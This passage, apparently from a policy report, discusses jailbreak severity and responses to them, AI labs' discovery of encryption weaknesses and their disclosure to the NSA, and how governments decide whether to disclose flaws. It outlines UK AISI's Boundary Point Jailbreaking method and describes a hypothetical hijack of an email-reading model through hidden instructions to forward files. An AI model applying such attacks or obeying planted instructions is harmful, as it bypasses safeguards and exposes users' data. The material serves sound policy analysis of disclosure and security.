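During the talks over Fable 5 in June, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan. If that were the condition for releasing a model, a jailbreak's severity would not matter, because even a trivial one would keep the model offline.

Anthropic considers complete resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model. Resilient Cyber reports that the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, guardrails must block every harmful phrasing and still let the model answer harmless requests. The article leaves out this second requirement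 when it explains the result by saying that finite rules cannot cover the infinite ways of phrasing a request, since a single rule that blocks every message would cover them all.

A proof that some jailbreak always exists does not show how long it takes to find or how much harm it does. The evidence on those points has changed quickly. According to CNAS, in January 2026 testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's latest defences, though they found narrower ones.

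The next month UK AISI introduced a stronger attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An outsider usually learns only that a system blocked a prompt, not how close the prompt came to getting through. UK AISI's testers solved this by adding random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some got through, and using the share that did as a score. They then gradually removed the distortions, adjusting the attack to keep the score high, until undistorted prompts got through as well.

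Before the release of Fable 5, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS takes this account from Anthropic's documentation and does not call the jailbreak universal, so the account does not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Newer models are not fully resistant either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries against Astra. In practice, similar attempts tend to fail together, and the developer may ban the account long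 before the 50th try.

Models still differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Officials could reasonably require a developer to match its best competitor, or to fix any jailbreak above a certain severity within a few days. Requiring that no jailbreak exist would rule out every useful model.

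### Matching the response to the severity

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. CNAS lists responses that a government could seek, from mildest to strongest:

- repairing the particular jailbreak
- correcting the safeguards more generally
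- limiting access to users with a verified identity
- cutting off public access.

The government could also protect likely targets. If a jailbreak made it easier to attack water companies, for example, officials could help those companies fix their systems while the developer worked on the model.

Neither proposal assigns a response to each level of severity, but a lab could match them roughly. It could record a CJS-0 finding and fix a CJS-1 or CJS-2 jailbreak in its next classifier update. A CJS-3 might justify blocking the affected kind of task for unverified users until a fix was ready. Only a CJS-4 that the lab could not contain would justify taking the whole model offline. By this standard, the response to Amazon's report would have been to record it, judging by Anthropic's evidence, or to limit security work temporarily, judging by the administration's reading.

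The milder responses require preparation. If Anthropic had already verified its security customers, it might have kept serving some of them in June. Anthropic says Fable 5 will block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and exploit development until it can better limit these uses to known good actors.

Anthropic now receives reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for security flaws. HackerOne's staff review the submissions, so they make the first judgement of severity. To show what counts, Anthropic published examples of what its classifiers should block. Getting Fable 5 to write ransomware would clearly qualify, but getting it to debug ordinary code would not, because the model is supposed to do that. A prompt that reveals the model's standing instructions is also outside the programme,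 since Anthropic publishes those instructions.

Jailbreaks that get a model to find vulnerabilities are the hardest for a researcher to judge. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and puts the rest in a low-risk category. Before reporting such a jailbreak, a researcher would ideally run the same code through several other models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's examples. The results would give Anthropic's reviewers a first estimate of capability gain. They could also help the reviewers decide when to tell the government, since Anthropic has promised to report "significant" jailbreaks but has not tied that word to a CJS level.

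## What happened when labs reported weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. This time the labs went to the government themselves, and the problem was in mathematics that everyone shares rather than in a product. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research. On 2 December it warned the public without naming the affected algorithms. Anthropic had been much more open about the less serious results it published in July.

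### The attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. The attacks exploit weaknesses in the methods themselves, whereas the model had earlier found mistakes in how programmers applied such methods.

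The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine. NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would permit an attack, but didn't know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected effort of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal.

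The second attack concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for parties who share a secret key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds look up intermediate results in a huge table. In one step, the attacker had to try 256 possible values, and Mythos Preview devised a mathematical fingerprint that is the same for all of them. This made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack does not work on the full ten rounds, and even on seven it is still impractical because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

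Each result cost about $100,000 in model use. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why the checking took longer in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Anyone can run the HAWK code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. If an attack is too large to run, experts have to check any claimed speedup, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if they confirm that it proves the right statement. A government that receives such a report therefore needs good mathematicians of its own, which is one reason to send it to the NSA.

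Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the research to the US government and industry partners. It posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it released the papers. Disclosure was easy in this case because no product uses HAWK or seven-round AES, so nobody had to replace anything. Anthropic wrote that academics, industry and governments should work out how to respond if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

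### The findings that the labs kept secret

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the two companies wrote that researchers at each had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

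The NSA had already confirmed part of this on 2 December, when it announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Other details come from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that the labs and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and that the labs told CAISI as well as the NSA. Google also reported progress, though less than the other two. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This can be compatible with the labs' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public, because an attack within reach of a company with enormous data centres might still be far beyond ordinary criminals.

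### What is affected, and what is not

Much of today's encryption depends on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a powerful enough quantum computer could. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the alternative as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms rely on different mathematical problems.

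The labs wrote that their secret findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Organisations therefore still need to switch to those standards, as they already did to protect against quantum computers, but they may need to do so sooner. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete theirs by mid-2027.

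Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the weak algorithms or said how weak they are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs replacing. RSA and elliptic curve cryptography are the two main families of public-key encryption in use today. But Prince may only have been giving a simple rule for what to replace, since a quantum computer would break both.

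The NSA's guidance is some evidence against a collapse of RSA. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that commonly secure websites and cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not describe these methods as broken, and it suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. It would be unlikely to recommend this for military networks if it expected an attacker to break such keys soon.

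The events are harder to follow because Anthropic published separate research on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. It describes a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown it to outside cryptographers and the government, and wrote that it lowered long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice but had no practical consequences for today's systems. The NSA left the standards unchanged. The labs' assurance about post-quantum standards covers only the secret findings, so it does not mean that AI has found no cause for concern in those standards.

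### Did the labs stop their research?

The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

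*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused their research at the NSA's request. Google's research had practically stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports the request but writes that it is unclear whether every lab complied.

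None of the companies has confirmed a pause. OpenAI referred Reuters to its joint statement with Anthropic, which does not mention one. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to acknowledging a pause on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. According to Geo News, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results. His comments suggest that officials have a say in how OpenAI conducts the research, but not necessarily that OpenAI stopped it.

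The labs probably paused at least some of their work. The reports agree on the main points and the companies have not denied them, although the journalists may have shared sources. It is less clear what the pause covered. A lab could stop developing new attacks while still testing what each model can do before release, and the joint statement describes such testing in the present tense. Anthropic published its lattice papers while its research was supposedly on hold, though it may have finished them before the pause.

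If the October date is right, Anthropic probably found the more serious weaknesses between August and October, because in July it had called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found. That would have given the government roughly two to four months before the public warning.

The NSA may want longer-lasting controls. Reuters' sources say the agency has sent AI companies draft rules that would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The labs have already announced safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption, so they have voluntarily accepted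 something close to the proposed limit on customers.

### A secret that came out in a week

The findings stayed secret for months. Then rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, and that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. According to Faisal, the NSA made its request weeks before the rumours about Anthropic began.

The official account emerged in pieces:

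- **30 November:** Anthropic published its lattice research. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs.
- **2 December:** The NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies backed it, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.
- **3 December:** The Financial Times reported that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. British officials confirmed that there was a new discovery.
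- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the findings were theirs.

VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and attributes the timing to officials' alarm about the findings, including a fear that China could steal the labs' work. The rumours may have added to the pressure, but none of these accounts shows that they forced the NSA to issue the warning.

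The warning caused confusion. The NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but on the same day it joined CISA and the White House cyber office in a statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, since a danger can be serious without being imminent. But the NSA had not explained whether its warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers from two days earlier. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

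Rumour and leaks more clearly influenced the statements of 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these as a coordinated attempt to calm people after a chaotic week. It quotes a US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement alongside the labs' own, calling it critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", probably a reference to their voluntary pact with the administration. The labs gave up little by confirming their role, because the Financial Times had reported it two days earlier.

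### How Britain found out

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ, learned of the findings from its American partner rather than from the labs, according to its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. He told journalists on 3 December that the news had come through classified channels. Constantin (2026) identifies the partner as the NSA in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

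Whitehouse said the discovery was "new" and "valid", affected algorithms already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research. This settled the question that the NSA had left open the day before. But he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

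A classified briefing warns an ally early, but the American agency still decides how much the ally can repeat. Whatever the NCSC knew in private, it gave British organisations only general advice, which was to act urgently on the existing timetable for moving to post-quantum encryption. No published account describes UK AISI playing a part in this case, and its agreements with the labs were not designed for this kind of flaw.

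### Compared with Fable 5

| | Fable 5 jailbreak | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Amazon, about Anthropic's model | Anthropic and OpenAI, about discoveries by their own models |
| What was at stake | Possible help with hacking from one released model | Encryption in use across the internet |
| Time from report to public action | About a day | Probably months |
| Who controlled publication | Each side published its own version of events | The labs and the government consulted each other, but the NSA spoke first and leaks upset the plan |
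| What the government asked for | Withdrawal of the model | Reportedly, a pause in research or its confinement to a small team |
| Legal basis | An export-control order | None made public |

The potential harm was much greater in the encryption case, yet the government's public response was milder. One reason is that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, so officials had no product to withdraw from customers. The claim that the NSA has secretly held back other models is separate and poorly supported. The labs also brought the evidence themselves and knew more about the findings than anyone else, whereas in June Anthropic had to guess what worried the officials.

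The government also needed the labs' cooperation more in this case. An export order could shut down Fable 5, but no order could remove a mathematical weakness, and a public dispute might have shown others where to look for it. Reporting still seems to have hurt the labs, if it led the NSA to ask for a pause and draft rules on who may do the research.

### Secrecy and slowing down are different choices

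The case for keeping the methods secret is strong. A company can often patch a software flaw in weeks, but replacing encryption across banks, phones and government networks takes years. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied, so only secrecy about an attack can keep those messages private for a while longer. Even a hint about which algorithm is weak could save a hostile government months of searching.

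Secrecy also causes problems. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Johnson describes how the lack of detail allowed increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The NSA also has its own interest in keeping flaws secret (see the next section).

Pausing the research is harder to defend. In a December 2026 essay for Fortune, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the essay in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. *AI encryption research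 spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts likewise think controls on research would harm national security.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Clearance rules would also exclude many foreign researchers at American labs. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

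The best argument for a pause is the officials' fear of theft. A pause would help if China could get an attack most easily by stealing it from an American lab. But if Chinese labs would soon find the weaknesses themselves, a pause only leaves American defenders knowing less. Independent discovery looks fairly likely, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

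Defenders lose much more if the pause stops labs from testing new encryption algorithms than if it only stops them from developing attacks on weak older ones, for which the remedy is already known. Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at public code-breaking research, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mythos Preview, for example, found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on the algorithm. The NSA's request reportedly covers cryptography research in general, which would include testing new algorithms.

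## Can an agency that also breaks into systems be trusted with such reports?

The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and these two jobs conflict because Americans and foreigners often use the same software. If the agency learns of a flaw in a popular router before the manufacturer does, it can either tell the manufacturer or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on a foreign ministry, which leaves American hospitals with the same router exposed. It can rarely do both for long, since a patch protects the ministry too. A lab that reports a finding to the NSA therefore can't assume that the agency wants the problem fixed.

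The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Officials designed the process for ordinary software flaws, but it is the closest thing to a public rule on which findings an agency may keep.

### How the equities process works

The process dates from 2010, but the government revealed it only in 2014, after Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Officials denied the report and said the process favoured disclosure. Agencies had not followed it at first. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities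 in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

The White House published a revised charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) connects this to public pressure after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. The process has five steps:

1. An agency that finds a new flaw, not yet publicly known, describes it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
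2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. They have five business days to say whether the decision would affect their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, their specialists try to reach a consensus. If that fails, the review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

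The board can also warn only selected organisations about a flaw, or limit how agencies exploit it. Its members come from the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the office of the director of national intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. No company or member of the public has a seat.

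Under the charter, members should weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a patch. Against these defensive concerns, they weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider relations with industry and allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Zetter that even software companies struggle to estimate the risks a flaw poses, because they often don't know who has built their code into other products.

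Some flaws don't go through the review. An agency that buys a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets one from a foreign government under a memorandum, only has to report it to the board's chair. The review process is also set by policy, not law, so a president can change it after notifying Congress's intelligence committees.

Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Joyce wrote that agencies could use them against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. This argument is serious because an agency that disclosed every flaw would lose much of its ability to learn about attacks that foreign states are preparing, including attacks on the same hospitals.

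### How many flaws does the government disclose?

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, that the agency had already used many of them to gather intelligence was "a reasonable assumption." The percentage doesn't show how many flaws the NSA kept. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated the next year that it held dozens, though most of the audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds or more, according to Fortune (2016).

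The first official count came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the board had withheld the other ten in earlier years. ODNI does not know how many the makers patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

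The report omits the number of flaws the government kept secret. Officials have claimed in general terms that the government discloses more than 90% of submissions. If that was true of that year's new submissions, it kept at most three. But the board must have kept at least ten in earlier years, and neither number includes flaws that skip the review. By early 2025 the government had published only this one report, although the law requires reports going back to 2018. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies that break into systems outvote those that defend them.

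### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, even though some officials worried about what would happen if it leaked. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

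On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

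The NSA was not the only one at fault. Britain's National Audit Office reported that most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, and hospitals could have installed the patch that Microsoft had released for it two months earlier. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) instead attributes the health service's exposure to its reliance on Windows XP, an old system for which no patch was available. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to install the Windows 7 patch, and attackers would have found far fewer unpatched machines.

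Nobody outside the government knows whether the board ever reviewed EternalBlue. The NSA began using it when, by Daniel's account, the wider process was not working, so the case is better evidence of how an agency decides alone than of how the 2017 charter works. The NSA has since disclosed some serious flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about an error in how Windows checks digital certificates, and for the first time let the company publicly credit the agency.

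The British equities process, which GCHQ published in November 2018, also starts from a presumption of disclosure. The head of GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the committee that oversees the process and settles the hardest cases. This probably gives defenders more influence than they have in a process run from the NSA. The centre is still part of GCHQ, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how GCHQ applies the process, an outside check that the United States lacks.

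### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is ready and forbids sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. Few companies can write, test and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the ministry usually learns about a flaw while attackers could still use it.

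The ministry expects companies to report vulnerabilities to it early. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell and told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, as international practice recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly.

In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares such reports with China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking, as well as a company and a university centre with ties to military hackers. So people who hack for the state can probably see the reports, though Cary and Del Rosso did not trace a particular report to a particular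 attack.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 observed that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws during the rule's first year, and judged the rule a likely reason. Later figures fit this explanation without confirming it. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 such flaws exploited in 2025. It attributed 16 of them to state-sponsored groups and linked at least ten of those 16 to Chinese groups, twice their total for 2024. But Chinese groups have used more of these flaws over the past decade than any other country's groups, so they probably led before the rule existed. A rise four years after the rule could also have many causes.

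The rule has made foreign companies more careful. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending advance demonstration code for new flaws to companies in countries that require such reports. The change followed suspicions that a leak from its early-warning programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint software.

American law does not require companies to report flaws to intelligence agencies. However, the NSA's reported draft rules on code-breaking research would let it see significant results first. If those rules became compulsory, they would differ from China's mainly in what the agency may do with the information.

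### Does the process cover findings about AI?

The charter does not mention AI. Its definitions seem to apply to the kinds of finding that labs report as follows:

| Finding | Does the equities process seem to cover it? | What could an agency gain by keeping it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model finds in another company's software | Yes if the agency ran the model; unclear if a lab submitted the flaw | A way into systems that run the software |
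| A weakness in an encryption method | Probably, with the same doubt about submissions | Access to private messages, including old ones it has stored |
| A way to hijack an AI agent | Probably | Access to whatever the agent can reach |
| A jailbreak | Doubtful | Usually little |
| A dangerous capability | No | A head start in using the capability |

It is unclear whether the board would review flaws that labs report. Zetter says it reviews flaws found by the government, its contractors and foreign partners, and a lab that volunteers a finding is none of these. An agency might also argue that a lab's confidential report is exempt from review because it resembles a flaw bought under a nondisclosure agreement.

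A jailbreak fits the charter badly for a different reason. The charter covers weaknesses that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it leaves out the misuse of a product's normal features. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot only types text into it, which is its normal use. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in AI systems and finds that most differ fundamentally from software flaws. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that most attacks on models should not get CVE numbers because they exploit properties that all models share. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in this view. If officials agreed with NVIDIA, an agency could keep a jailbreak secret without asking anyone.

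Even if the board did review jailbreaks, it might keep them secret under its criteria. Lohn and Hoffman point out that makers are expected to patch disclosed flaws under American policy, and that flaws often stay secret when no patch is possible. Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one of many would bring no security benefit. GCHQ could apply this exemption to every model, since every model has some jailbreak. That would be a mistake, because developers can block whole classes of jailbreaks and users can switch off risky features while they wait for a fix. For this reason, Lohn and Hoffman recommend warning users as well as makers.

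The maker might not accept the warning either. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that, of 264 vendors, 115 had no stated position on AI flaws and 103 had a restrictive one. Their policies often excluded jailbreaks.

### What could a spy agency do with a jailbreak?

Suppose a foreign ministry uses a Chinese model to summarise its email, and the NSA learns of a jailbreak for that model. A jailbreak gives forbidden answers only to the person typing the prompts, so it would not by itself help the NSA spy on the ministry. The NSA would have to hijack the ministry's copy by getting its own text into what the model reads, perhaps by sending an email with hidden instructions to forward the minister's files. CAISI's testers hijacked ChatGPT Agent in broadly this way. Reports of hijacks are therefore much more useful to spies than reports of ordinary jailbreaks,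 although the same wording tricks can help with both.

If American companies ran the same model, keeping the hijack secret would leave them exposed too, just as keeping EternalBlue secret left American Windows users exposed. Disclosing it might help them less than a Windows patch would, because a developer cannot update downloaded copies of a model.

The NSA has little use for a jailbreak of an American model if it can get the model without safeguards. CPO Magazine reported in July that the NSA and CISA had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. The NSA might still want a lab to leave a jailbreak unfixed for a while and watch which foreign hackers used it. No such request is public, but a lab that depends on the government's goodwill would find it hard to refuse one.

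A stolen collection of jailbreaks would also be dangerous. A thief could immediately use universal jailbreaks against any model whose developer had not heard about them. Lohn and Hoffman judged in 2022 that attacks on AI models were too unreliable to do much harm, but that is no longer true of universal jailbreaks.

A model's dangerous capabilities matter most to an agency that attacks other countries' systems. A model that the government receives early under Executive Order 14409 can find flaws in foreign networks as well as American ones, and nothing in the order prevents the NSA from using it for both. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, criticizes the order for not specifying how flaws found by machines reach defenders. That criticism overlooks the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but the order does not require the NSA to send its own discoveries there.

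Those discoveries should go to the equities board, which may not be able to handle so many. The government disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while Anthropic alone has reported thousands. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change to deal with the number of flaws AI will find. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, sees growing tension between offence and defence as American and Chinese models get better at finding flaws, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

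AI also strengthens the case for disclosure. A 2017 RAND study found that flaws in one collection sold to the government generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported or accidentally removed them. At that time, an agency could reasonably hope that nobody else would soon find a flaw it kept secret. If Chinese models can find the same flaw within months, keeping it secret gives the NSA a shorter advantage and leaves Americans at greater risk.

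### Limiting what agencies may do with a report

A civilian body could receive reports first. Gold Eagle partly works this way, since reports enter through a system run by Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, which researchers have trusted for decades. But Moussouris told Geller that the centre has too few analysts for the task, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps run the clearinghouse. CAISI is the obvious civilian recipient for jailbreaks, but it already shares findings with the NSA through the TRAINS taskforce. Sending reports to a civilian body therefore protects the reporter only if rules control what that body passes on.

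Congress could forbid agencies to use submitted findings for attacks. The 2015 information-sharing act already contains a similar restriction, along with limits on regulatory use. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under the act only for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity and preventing serious harm or certain crimes, and these do not include breaking into foreign governments' systems. However, the act probably does not cover most jailbreaks. CISA made a simpler promise in 2020, when it issued a directive requiring federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their own systems. It said it would not submit any flaw it received or helped coordinate under that directive to the equities process, so those reports go straight to repair.

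Such a ban would be hard to enforce. The NSA could say that it had found the flaw itself before the lab's report arrived, and sometimes this would be true. The NSA could settle most disputes by recording each of its own discoveries, with a date, before its hackers see anything from a lab. An inspector with a security clearance could then compare the dates. Part of this record already exists, because agencies must submit new flaws to a secretariat under the equities process.

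It would be easier for the government to publish counts. Each year it could state how many findings it received from labs, how many it passed to someone who could fix them, how long this took, and how many it kept. These numbers would not help an attacker. The 2023 report shows that intelligence agencies can publish such figures, but also how easily they can leave out the important one. The NSA still discloses little about its dealings with labs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had asked labs to pause cryptography research.

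The usual reply is that only intelligence agencies have the skill and secrecy to handle the most dangerous findings. This is largely right about skill in encryption and advanced hacking, where a civilian office might not be able to tell a real weakness from a false alarm. But the NSA could check a finding without also deciding how long to keep it. The agency's defensive unit for AI, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined CAISI and CISA in publishing advice on AI incidents in October (NSA, 2026). That unit could examine a lab's report under a rule against passing it to the agency's hackers.

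The claim about secrecy is weaker. The NSA protects information better than most organisations, but the Shadow Brokers still obtained some of its most dangerous tools. A civilian office might have lost them sooner, but it would have had no reason to keep one of them, EternalBlue, for five years.

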